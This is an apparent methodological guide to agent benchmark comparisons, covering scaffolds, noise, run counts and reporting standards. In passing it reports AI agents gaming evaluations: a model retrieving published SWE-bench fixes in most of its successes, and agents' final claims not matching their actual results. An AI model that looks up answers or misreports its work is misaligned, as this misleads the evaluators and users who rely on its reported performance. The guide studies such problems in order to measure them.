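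Interactions between scaffold and model can be large. On the flight-delay task, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that the pi scaffold trailed OpenCode by 0.0039 AUC with GLM-5.3 Flash but led it by 0.0058 with the larger GLM-5.3. Averaged over the two models, the scaffolds differ by only 0.001, and a reader who saw only that average would wrongly conclude that the choice of scaffold hardly matters. When the interaction is this large, the results for each combination are more informative than the averages.

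### When a new model requires new tools

Sometimes an evaluator cannot test all four combinations. On most platforms, Claude Fable 5.2 rejects the older version of Anthropic's computer-use tool, which lets a model operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Comparing its score with an older model's published result may therefore change both the model and the tool. If the older model accepts the new tool, rerunning it with that tool solves most of the problem. In the invented example, this would give the fair comparison of 64% with 66%, but it would not show how the new model would have done with the old tool, so the interaction between model and tool would remain unknown.

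*Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark that tests coding agents in restricted environments, fixed Claude Code at version 2.1.206 and had finished its runs before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. That version could not run the new model, so the researchers used version 2.1.220 for Opus 5 only. They excluded Opus 5's failed requests under the old version, which could otherwise have been scored as failed tasks.

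The researchers justify the exception by noting that version 2.1.220 added only reliability fixes to 2.1.219, the first version to support Opus 5. That does not cover the changes between 2.1.206 and 2.1.219. They considered rerunning every earlier model too expensive. Rerunning one of them on 2.1.220 would have cost much less and shown whether the update changed its score, although the update might have affected Opus 5 differently.

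### How much versions and scaffolds matter

Updates to a mature scaffold often have little effect on the average score. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports one model's scores on four versions of Claude Code, from 2.1.105 to 2.1.259. They ranged from 68.4% to 69.8% on DeepSWE and from 87.3% to 88.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Run-to-run standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.7 points would be enough to explain these ranges, since four draws from a normal distribution span about two standard deviations on average. But testing four versions could easily miss a harmful change that lasted only a few days.

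*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold. With the model held fixed, the study found no significant improvement in scores, but token use nearly doubled. If a benchmark limits tokens or cost, that increase could make an agent fail tasks it used to complete.

Switching to a different scaffold can have a larger effect, but many comparisons don't separate that effect from chance. Liu and Han compared scaffold switches with reruns of the same configuration. They tested seven models with Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four of the models on most of the remaining tasks. On the hard tasks, switching scaffolds changed the result of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as a rerun did. On the larger set, the 90% confidence intervals for eight of the 12 differences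 between scaffolds excluded gaps of more than 5 points.

The exceptions went in both directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the larger set. This gap was associated with responses that reached the output limit, because OpenCode does not continue such responses. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each run, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. A result from one model therefore cannot show which scaffold is better in general.

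*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found larger differences among SWE-bench leaderboard entries. Scores for the same model with different scaffolds had a median range of 15.6 points. Repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold had a median range of 5.4 points, though there were only five such groups. Entries can also differ in their dates and settings, so scaffolds may not account for all of the 15.6 points.

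*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared three scaffold designs with five models, using the same tasks and conditions and three attempts per question. Changing the design changed a single model's accuracy by up to 28 points, but this was the largest of many differences, so it overstates the typical effect. The researchers had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from the structured designs on the harder questions.

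The disagreement partly reflects which scaffolds the researchers compared. Liu and Han tested three mature, widely used programs, while the GAIA study compared different ways of organising an agent's work. How well a scaffold connects to the benchmark also matters. Liu and Han cite one scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. Scaffold effects can still be large in well-replicated experiments. Devstral-2, for example, averaged 63.5% with one scaffold and 34.9% with another, over ten runs each.

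Averaging over models can make scaffold effects look small. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated that the range of model effects across benchmarks was 5.2 times the range of scaffold effects. Its statistical model gives each scaffold a single effect for all language models, so a scaffold that raises one model's score by 10 points and lowers another's by 10 would have an estimated effect close to zero.

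### When the scaffold does the model's work

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* examines ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which an agent downloads trade records from a deliberately unreliable service, removes duplicates and submits the result. The original scaffold handled every critical step itself, including retries, duplicates and submission. With this scaffold, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 on the published leaderboard, and a fixed script with no language model scored 96.8.

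Separately, the original scoring program checked the form of the submission and the agent's own report of its work, but not whether the records were correct. A set of invented records received the same score as the correct set.

The researchers varied the scaffold and the scoring program independently in a two-by-two experiment with seven models, one task and five seeds. With the original scaffold, all seven models submitted identical files, so they tied under both scoring methods. With a scaffold that made the models do the work themselves and a scoring program that compared their records with the correct ones, four models scored 1.0, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0. Correcting the scoring program affected the ranking only when the researchers also changed the scaffold.

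Removing the scaffold's help gives a model extra tasks, so the result doesn't measure its judgement alone. In an intermediate setup, Llama retrieved about 83% of the records. When it had to do everything, it submitted an empty file and scored 0. That score reflects a failure to write out the data, and Llama could do better in a product whose software handled that step.

The same researchers tested three models with the four scaffolds supplied with τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. Changing only the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one scaffold and came last under another. This is much weaker evidence than the ComtradeBench experiment, because each score came from one attempt at each of 15 tasks, so a change of 0.267 is only four tasks, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

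### Memory, networks and benchmark versions

The computing resources available to an agent also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, using the same scaffold at six resource levels, from strict limits to none. At the strictest level, the system stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the resources recommended for the task. Success rates were 6 percentage points higher without limits than at the strictest level (p < 0.01).

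Fewer crashes explain only part of this. Raising the limit to three times the recommendation reduced infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate did not change significantly, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely reduced errors by another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4 points. The additional resources let the agent use methods that were otherwise impossible, such as installing large software packages.

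A resource limit can favour one model over another. On a task about fitting a statistical model, some models begin by installing standard data-science packages, which exhausts the memory under a tight limit. Others write their own code for the mathematics and need much less memory. Anthropic recommends specifying both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system stops the container, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the resources are known to match.

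The effect depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Terminal-Bench has since adopted this kind of calibration. Marten's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* credits the benchmark's method for setting resources to Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study.

Access to the internet and a project's history can matter more than memory, because agents can look up the published fix. Cursor, which sells a coding tool and develops its own models, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix instead of deriving it in 63% of its successful SWE-bench Pro solutions. After Cursor hid the project history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The gap between the two models grew from 12.4 to 19.0 points. Comparing an old result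 from an open environment with a new result from a closed one could make a better model look worse.

Benchmark tasks also change between versions. Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 tasks for version 2.1. The pass rate rose most on tasks that agents had failed because of outdated software, unsuitable resource limits or faulty instructions. These corrections make the benchmark more valid, but an old model's score on version 2.0 cannot be compared directly with a new model's score on 2.1.

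Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a larger revision, made in February 2026. Epoch, a research organisation that publishes benchmark results, changed its testing system's scaffold, environments and token limits together, and scores improved significantly. It reran key models and by default displays only results from the new version. This keeps the published comparisons consistent but does not show which change raised the scores.

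METR (2026) tested a software change and a task change separately. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with 50% reliability. It replaced its own evaluation software, Vivaria, with Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and expanded its task set from 170 to 228. For three models, METR published estimates for all four combinations, in minutes:

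| Model | Vivaria, old tasks | Inspect, old tasks | Vivaria, new tasks | Inspect, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

In a paired analysis of the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates with Vivaria than with Inspect. METR suggests that Vivaria's scaffold and prompts suited them slightly better. On the new tasks, the software made very little difference. For o3, the new tasks had a larger effect than the new software, adding 22 minutes with Vivaria and 41 with Inspect. The confidence intervals are wide, so the difference between those two increases could be due to chance, but the table supports METR's conclusion that the software caused only a small share of the changes in its estimates.

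### One scaffold for all models or the best for each

Giving every model the same scaffold removes an obvious difference in how they are tested and is cheaper than testing several scaffolds. Epoch AI thinks a standardised scaffold is usually enough for comparing models and warns that customising it for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. Task-specific scaffolds can also give models improper help. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which runs models with both general and task-specific scaffolds, excluded one τ-bench scaffold because leaked benchmark data had invalidated its results.

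A common scaffold is not necessarily neutral. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives an example from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. It tested models with Terminus-2, a simple command-line scaffold, and reran the GPT models with OpenAI's Codex:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
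| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | Not tested | 53.4% |

Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points with the common scaffold, but GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3 points in the developers' own results. GPT-5.4 nano also scores far lower with Terminus-2 than with Codex. Even with Codex, CAIS measured 3 points less for GPT-5.4 than OpenAI reported. Other conditions may therefore have differed too, so the developers' scores are not a clean comparison of the models with their best scaffolds.

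Models can depend on the scaffold they were developed with. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another. Anthropic adjusts Claude Code for each new model before release. A scaffold that an evaluator froze a year ago may therefore suit older models better than new ones and make progress look slower than it is.

Giving each model its best scaffold measures what a user could achieve with a good setup. But if an evaluator tries seven scaffolds and reports each model's highest score, that score partly reflects luck. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tested ten models with seven scaffolds, avoids this by choosing a scaffold on some tasks and measuring the gain on others. The search also has to be equally thorough for every model, or models with more scaffolds to choose from gain an advantage. Vendor scaffolds can introduce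 further differences because, as Epoch AI notes, some set or adjust the reasoning effort in ways an evaluator cannot control.

Testing every model with several scaffolds shows whether the ranking depends on the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues tested three models with three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with two runs per combination. In six of nine comparisons, switching scaffolds reversed the order of two models. With so few tasks and runs, some of these reversals could be due to chance. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports another reversal in a test of 45 tasks, where DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat a MiniMax model with Codex but lost to it with OpenCode.

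The number of scaffolds an evaluator needs depends on the benchmark. Hardy and colleagues estimated how well model rankings agreed across scaffolds, from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, but only 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing. The second estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 0.004 to 0.58). Hardy and colleagues recommend using several scaffolds to support claims about the underlying model.

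The right scaffold for testing a claim about a product is the one the product uses, even if it suits one model better. For a claim about models, a reasonable main test runs every model in the same frozen scaffold, and a second test runs each model in its vendor's own scaffold. If Opus 4.6 leads with Terminus-2 and GPT-5.4 leads when each model uses its vendor's scaffold, the evaluator has evidence about specific model-scaffold pairings but no basis for calling either model better in general.

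## How to report a model comparison

Few benchmark papers let readers judge whether a difference between two models could be due to chance. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The figure is approximate because two reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately across the full set of questions. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

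Similarly, Bjarnason and colleagues observe that papers on agents seldom state how many runs they used. Some recent evaluations do report uncertainty. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for example, charts 95% confidence intervals for each model's success at turning a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Readers also need to know whether such an interval applies to similar tasks as well or only to those in the benchmark.

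A comparison that gives readers this information can follow seven steps:

1. Name the claim and the smallest difference that matters.
2. Run a pilot to estimate the run-to-run standard deviation.
3. Calculate the number of runs.
4. Fix and record the configuration.
5. Alternate the models' runs in time.
6. Analyse the results task by task.
7. Publish every attempt.

### Before the main runs

Suppose a company will replace model A with the more expensive model B only if B's accuracy is at least 2 percentage points higher. To decide, the company should test both models with its own scaffold and temperature. It cares about performance on similar tasks, not just those in the benchmark.

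The threshold also lets the company decide in advance how it will interpret the result:

| 95% interval for B's lead | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entirely above 2 points | B is better by enough to matter |
| Entirely above 0, with 2 inside the interval | B is better, but perhaps by too little to matter |
| Entirely between −2 and 2 points | Any difference is too small to matter |
| Includes 0 and also 2 or −2 | Not resolved |

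The same rules apply in reverse if A leads. The last two rows are easy to confuse because neither result shows which model is better. The third row is evidence that the models are about equally good, while the fourth means that the evaluator needs more data.

Preregistration means writing down the claim, the analysis and the rules for excluding attempts before collecting data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it best practice, and its version includes approving a draft of the report before work on the tested model begins.

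The pilot starts with a few tasks to catch bugs and confirm that the logs are complete. The Network also recommends comparing these early results with the developer's published scores, because a provider may be serving a faulty or compressed version of the model. The evaluator then runs each model twice on the whole benchmark to measure how much its score varies between runs.

The total scores from a few runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. With three scores, the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. Counting the tasks whose result changed between two runs gives a much more precise estimate. If the result changed on 112 of 500 tasks, the estimated run-to-run standard deviation is 1.5 points, and the true value is probably between 1.4 and 1.6. This method misses disturbances that affect a whole run, so the evaluator should later check that full-run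 scores don't vary more than this estimate predicts.

An evaluator who adjusts prompts or settings during the pilot has to use tasks that are not in the final evaluation. The Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. On a 500-task benchmark, that could leave only 125 tasks for the final evaluation. The run-to-run standard deviation would double to 3 points, and detecting a 2-point gain would take 36 runs per model instead of nine, with the same total number of attempts covering a quarter of the tasks. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and considers the absolute size of the tuning set more important, so an evaluator with 500 tasks could reasonably tune on 50 and keep 450 for the final evaluation.

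The usual formula gives nine runs per model for a 2-point difference and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, with a 20% chance of missing a real 2-point gain. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reducing this chance to 5% takes 15 runs per model, and that keeping it at 20% with a stricter significance level of 1% takes 14. Showing that two equally good models differ by less than 2 points also takes more runs. Nine runs per model give about a 61% chance of showing this, and 12 give an 80% chance.

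The evaluator has to choose the number of runs in advance. Someone who tests for significance after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result has about a 14% chance, instead of 5%, of finding a difference between identical models. Pilot runs can count towards the total if the configuration has not changed and the decision to continue did not depend on which model was ahead.

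### Running and analysing the comparison

Fixing the configuration means choosing exact versions of the model, SDK, tools and container, and turning off automatic updates. Programmers often leave such choices open. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine poor practices in software that uses language models, including leaving the temperature or reasoning effort unset and not specifying the model's version. The paper's scanning tool found at least one of these practices in 73.5% of 692 open-source projects. The projects were ordinary programs, not evaluations, and some of the nine practices have little to do with repeatability. The list also includes specifying too many sampling parameters, so recording every setting, including defaults, is a better rule for evaluators than setting every parameter.

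The evaluation program should save these details automatically with each run. The Network's list includes the model version, the provider, the prompt templates and the exact version of the evaluation code. The Network also recommends labelling each log as a debugging, tuning or final run. These labels keep debugging and tuning runs out of the average and make it easier to see whether the evaluator left out an unfavourable final run.

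Alternating the models' runs reduces the error caused by gradual changes in the network, the websites an agent visits or the evaluator's own machines. Suppose such a change lowers every score by 0.2 points a day, and the evaluator completes one run a day for 12 days. If model A takes the first six days and B the last six, B appears 1.2 points worse relative to A than it is. Alternating A and B reduces this error to 0.2 points, and repeating the order A, B, B, A removes it. Alternation can't correct a change that affects only one model, such as an unannounced update by its provider, but comparing that model's early and late runs may reveal it.

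The evaluator also needs a rule for attempts that fail because of the infrastructure. One sign Sediqin and colleagues used was the absence of tool calls. But an agent that gives up immediately also makes no tool calls, so discarding such attempts could hide a real weakness.

The evaluator calculates each model's success rate on each task and subtracts A's from B's. The average of the 500 differences is B's lead. If the claim extends to similar tasks, the standard error of the lead is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √500. For example, a standard deviation of 24.6 points gives a standard error of 1.1 points. If the claim covers only these 500 tasks, the standard error comes from the variation between repeated attempts and is smaller.

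Publishing every attempt lets other people check the analysis or compare a new model task by task. Nine runs of each of two models on 500 tasks fill only 9,000 table rows, each listing the model, task, run number, start time, result, token count and reason for stopping. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) also asks for full transcripts, which let other people check how an agent reached its result. It reports that transcripts from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench revealed wrong charges and refunds as the most common rule violations across all the models tested.

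Publishing full transcripts can also expose a benchmark's questions and answers to companies training new models, which makes later scores less trustworthy. An evaluator using a private benchmark can publish the result of every attempt under a task number and show the transcripts only to reviewers.

### What to report

The written report should contain at least the following:

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
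| Result | Number of runs, mean, run-to-run standard deviation and interval for the difference |
| What the interval covers | These tasks only, or similar tasks as well |
| Model | Exact identifier, provider and dates of the runs |
| Temperature, top_p, top_k and seed | For each: the value set, "left at default" or "not settable" |
| Reasoning effort | Level requested and average tokens used |
| Software | Versions of the SDK, scaffold, tools, harness and benchmark |
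| Instructions | Full system prompt and any instruction files the agent loaded |
| Limits | Time, turns, tokens, cost, memory and internet access |
| Safeguards | Whether the provider's safety filters were on |
| Failures | Retries, infrastructure failures and exclusions, counted separately for each model |

The three labels for sampling settings show whether the evaluator chose a value or the provider applied it by default, which is unclear when a report lists only "temperature 1.0". If a setting is labeled "left at default", the provider could have changed its value since the evaluation. "Not settable" also covers services that accept a value and ignore it.

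Retries belong in the report because they can change what the score measures. If the harness gives an agent a second try whenever its first repair fails the tests, the result is close to pass@2, even if the score is reported as pass@1. Repeating an attempt after a server failure doesn't have this effect if the failure was unrelated to the agent's work.

### An example report

A report on an invented comparison could read as follows:

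> Averaged over nine runs each, Model B solved 62.3% of the 500 tasks in Benchmark X 2.1 and Model A solved 61.2%, with run-to-run standard deviations of 1.6 and 1.4 points. B's lead of 1.1 points has a 95% interval from −0.3 to 2.5 for these tasks and from −1.1 to 3.3 for similar tasks. The smallest difference that matters, chosen before the first run, is 2 points. Both intervals include 0 and 2, so the comparison is not resolved. A solved 34% of the tasks in all nine runs, and B solved 27%. The model identifiers were A-2026-09-14 and B-2026-10-02, both on their developers' own services with the standard safety filters on. The runs took place from November 3 to 20, 2026, one a day, in the repeating order A, B, B, A. Both models ran at "high" reasoning effort. A used its default temperature of 1.0 and default top_p of 0.95. B's service does not accept either setting at this effort, and its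 developer does not publish the values it uses. Neither service accepts a top_k or a seed. A used an average of 41,000 output tokens per task and B used 58,000. Both models ran in Scaffold Y 3.2.1 with its built-in file editor and command line, under Harness Z 1.8.0, without an agent SDK. The published code includes the full system prompt. Each attempt had a limit of 60 minutes and 16 GB of memory, with no internet access and no limit on turns or cost. Server or container failures interrupted 31 of A's 4,500 attempts and 16 of B's. The harness repeated each interrupted attempt once. Four of A's and one of B's failed again and count as unsolved. Excluding them would change each score by less than 0.1 points. The results file lists every attempt, including the interrupted ones.

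B could be 2.5 points better on these tasks, which would justify its price, or slightly worse, so the verdict doesn't mean that the models are equal. If the company cannot afford more runs, it has no good evidence for paying more for B. A also solved more tasks in all nine runs, even though B had the higher average, so A may suit a company that needs the same task to work every time.

Readers learn from the sentence about Model B's temperature that the evaluator didn't choose the value, could not have chosen it at that effort level, and doesn't know what it was. They would not have learned any of this from the phrase "default settings".

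### Where published guidance conflicts

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend estimating pass@1 from several runs, calculating how many runs the comparison needs, and reporting pass@k and pass^k for more than one attempt. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* recommends reporting the ICC, the variation within tasks and the number of attempts per task.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and accepted comments until March 31. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents its recommendations as preliminary and voluntary. The International Network's July 2026 guide builds on the NIST draft. It leaves problems specific to testing agents to other documents, but notes that many of its practices also apply to agent testing.

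The advice differs most on how many attempts to make:

| Guidance | Attempts per task | Additional figures to report |
|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | As many as the power calculation requires | pass@k and pass^k |
| *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* | 8 to 16 for structured tasks, possibly more than 32 for complex reasoning | ICC and variation within tasks |
| NIST's draft AI 800-2, as Princeton University describes it | A trade-off between cost and uncertainty | Results for individual tasks |
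| Princeton University | Several, as a requirement; five in its own tests | Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety |
| International Network | Several, balanced against the budget | Standard errors or intervals |

The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated attempts a basic requirement. They argue that two models with the same accuracy can be very different to work with, because users can avoid or fix the tasks a model always fails, but not if it fails different tasks each time. A single run can't distinguish the two models, so this is a good argument for requiring some repetition, but it doesn't establish that five attempts are enough. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, five runs per model can reliably detect only differences of about 2.7 points or more.

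The large numbers in the ICC proposal are those needed to estimate the ICC itself. A comparison of average scores can need fewer or more, so an evaluator who only wants to know whether B beats A should use the power calculation.

The ICC proposal also advises adding new tasks and repeating them only when no more are available, whereas Bjarnason and colleagues repeat a fixed benchmark. Adding tasks suits a claim about general ability, while repeating runs suits a claim about a fixed set of tasks.

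The proposal's rule that accuracy improvements are trustworthy only if the ICC also improves is misleading. The agent in the earlier example always solves 200 of 500 tasks, solves 150 half the time and never solves the other 150. If an update lets it solve 75 of the tasks it never solved half the time and changes nothing else, its accuracy rises from 55% to 62.5%. But its ICC falls from 0.70 to 0.52 because its results now vary between runs on more tasks, so the rule would reject a real improvement. Reporting the ICC is still useful if readers also get the variation within tasks, as the proposal recommends.

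In an example from NIST, a group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about whether logical arguments are valid. Accuracy alone doesn't show two differences between the sets. The models answered each table question more consistently from one attempt to the next, and the table questions varied more in how often the models got them right.

That example comes from AI 800-3, NIST's separate report on statistical methods, which favours generalized linear mixed models. These jointly estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. They can give narrower intervals than simple averages for performance on similar questions, but they rely on more assumptions. A paired average is a better main result because readers can check it with a spreadsheet, and the mixed-model results can be reported as a supplement.

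The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu and colleagues, deals with errors that repeated runs can't fix, such as a test suite that rejects correct repairs. Sediqin and colleagues describe it as a manual checklist for the validity of a benchmark's tasks and scoring. Faulty scoring can also distort other measures of a model's reliability. When the Princeton researchers removed τ-bench tasks with known scoring errors, nearly every agent scored better at predicting its own success, because confident, correct answers were no longer marked wrong. An evaluator should therefore check the scoring before paying for repeated runs.

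### Reducing the cost

The main objection to repeated runs is the computing time they take. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU hours for 80 runs of their two smaller models, or about 44 hours per run. At that rate, comparing two such agents with nine runs each would take about 790 GPU hours. Bjarnason and colleagues accept that this is a serious burden for university researchers but argue that decisions based on noise waste more resources in the long term. That argument is convincing for a company about to change its main model, but a student with a fixed budget would do better to choose a design that fits the budget and claim only what that design can support.

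The simplest way to save runs is to compare fewer models. With 36 runs, an evaluator could test 12 models three times each or four models nine times each. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, three runs per model can reliably detect gaps as small as 3.4 points, and nine runs can detect gaps as small as 2 points. Twelve models also form 66 pairs, so if all 12 were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about three false differences on average.

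An evaluator comparing all 12 models could run each one once and drop those at least ten points behind the leader, since differences that large seldom come from chance at this noise level. The final comparison should use only new runs, because models survive the first round partly through luck.

The partial repeats that Cheng and colleagues proposed add an error estimate to a single run. Repeating a random 125 of 500 tasks requires 25% more task runs. If 28 of the 125 results change, the run-to-run standard deviation is about 1.5 points, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 1.7. A gap between two single runs then has to exceed about 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the evaluator knows not to report a 2-point gap as a real difference. The partial repeats do little to reduce the noise itself.

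Concentrating extra attempts on unstable tasks can save more, because repeating a task that always passes or always fails adds no information. If an evaluator already knew which 150 of the 500 tasks were unstable for the example agent, they could run those five times each and the other 350 once. Those 1,100 attempts would give a result as precise as running all 500 tasks five times, which takes 2,500 attempts.

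Choosing which tasks to repeat by their first result biases the score. Repeating only the failed tasks raises it, because tasks that passed by luck don't get a second try that could lower it. Suppose the example agent, whose true accuracy is 55%, solves 275 tasks in its first run, and the evaluator repeats the 225 it failed. About 75 of those failed through bad luck, and half of the 75 now pass. The score rises to 62.5% if the second result replaces the first, or to 58.8% if the evaluator averages the two results for each repeated task.

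Repeating only the tasks with mixed pilot results can also cause bias, even though it looks fairer. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time will pass both of two pilot attempts 81% of the time, and the task then keeps a perfect score because it isn't repeated. If the pilot results are mixed, many extra attempts will bring the task's score close to 90%. Overall, the task's score averages about 97%. Errors in the other direction on hard tasks may cancel this, but only if the benchmark has the right balance of easy and hard tasks.

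To avoid both biases, the evaluator can use earlier results only to decide how many new attempts each task gets, give every task at least one new attempt, and calculate the score from the new attempts alone. This works best with existing records from the same agent or an earlier version of it. Running a pilot just to find the unstable tasks can take more attempts than it saves. If records from a different model lead the evaluator to repeat the wrong tasks, the score will be less precise but still unbiased.

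The International Network considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation are good practice. A cheaper design is easier to defend if the evaluator chose it before seeing the results and based the interval on the attempts actually made.

### Reading old single-run results

Most published comparisons will never get a second run, but many still contain useful evidence. Results for individual tasks are the most valuable part because a reader can use them to carry out the simple paired test.

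If only the total scores are available, the reader can still use the binomial formula to calculate a cautious threshold for how far two scores must differ to rule out chance. For single runs of two agents that score around 31% and 33% on 500 tasks, the threshold is about 5.8 points. Using a standard deviation of 1.5 points from a similar agent on the same benchmark lowers it to 4.2 points, but that standard deviation is a guess, because noise varies between agents and scaffolds. Neither threshold accounts for the possibility that a published score was the best of several runs.

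Results on several benchmarks can be informative together even if each is too noisy alone. If two models were equal, chance would produce a split of nine to one or wider, in either direction, on only about 2% of sets of ten separate benchmarks with single runs. Even then, a consistent difference in settings could explain the split. For example, running model A with low reasoning effort and model B with high effort on every benchmark would bias all ten results in the same direction.

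Saved transcripts and outputs allow other checks without running the agent again. Sediqin and colleagues reran the original scoring program, checked whether the agent had computed its answers, and compared its final claim with the actual result. They then tested each result's stability with new runs. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) on Agents' Last Exam met all four conditions, compared with 42.2% of 180 passes on Terminal-Bench, where instability was the main reason for failure. A pass that fell short was not necessarily wrong, because this group included passes whose scoring the researchers could not repeat offline.

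If the old model and software are still available, one new run is more useful than any of these calculations. Counting the tasks whose result changed between the two runs gives an estimate of the noise, and the two scores can be averaged. A large shift in the total suggests that the service or the environment has changed, so the old score should not be compared with new ones. If the model is no longer available, an accurate report of the old result gives "31% in one run on this date", followed by the known settings and a list of the unknown ones.
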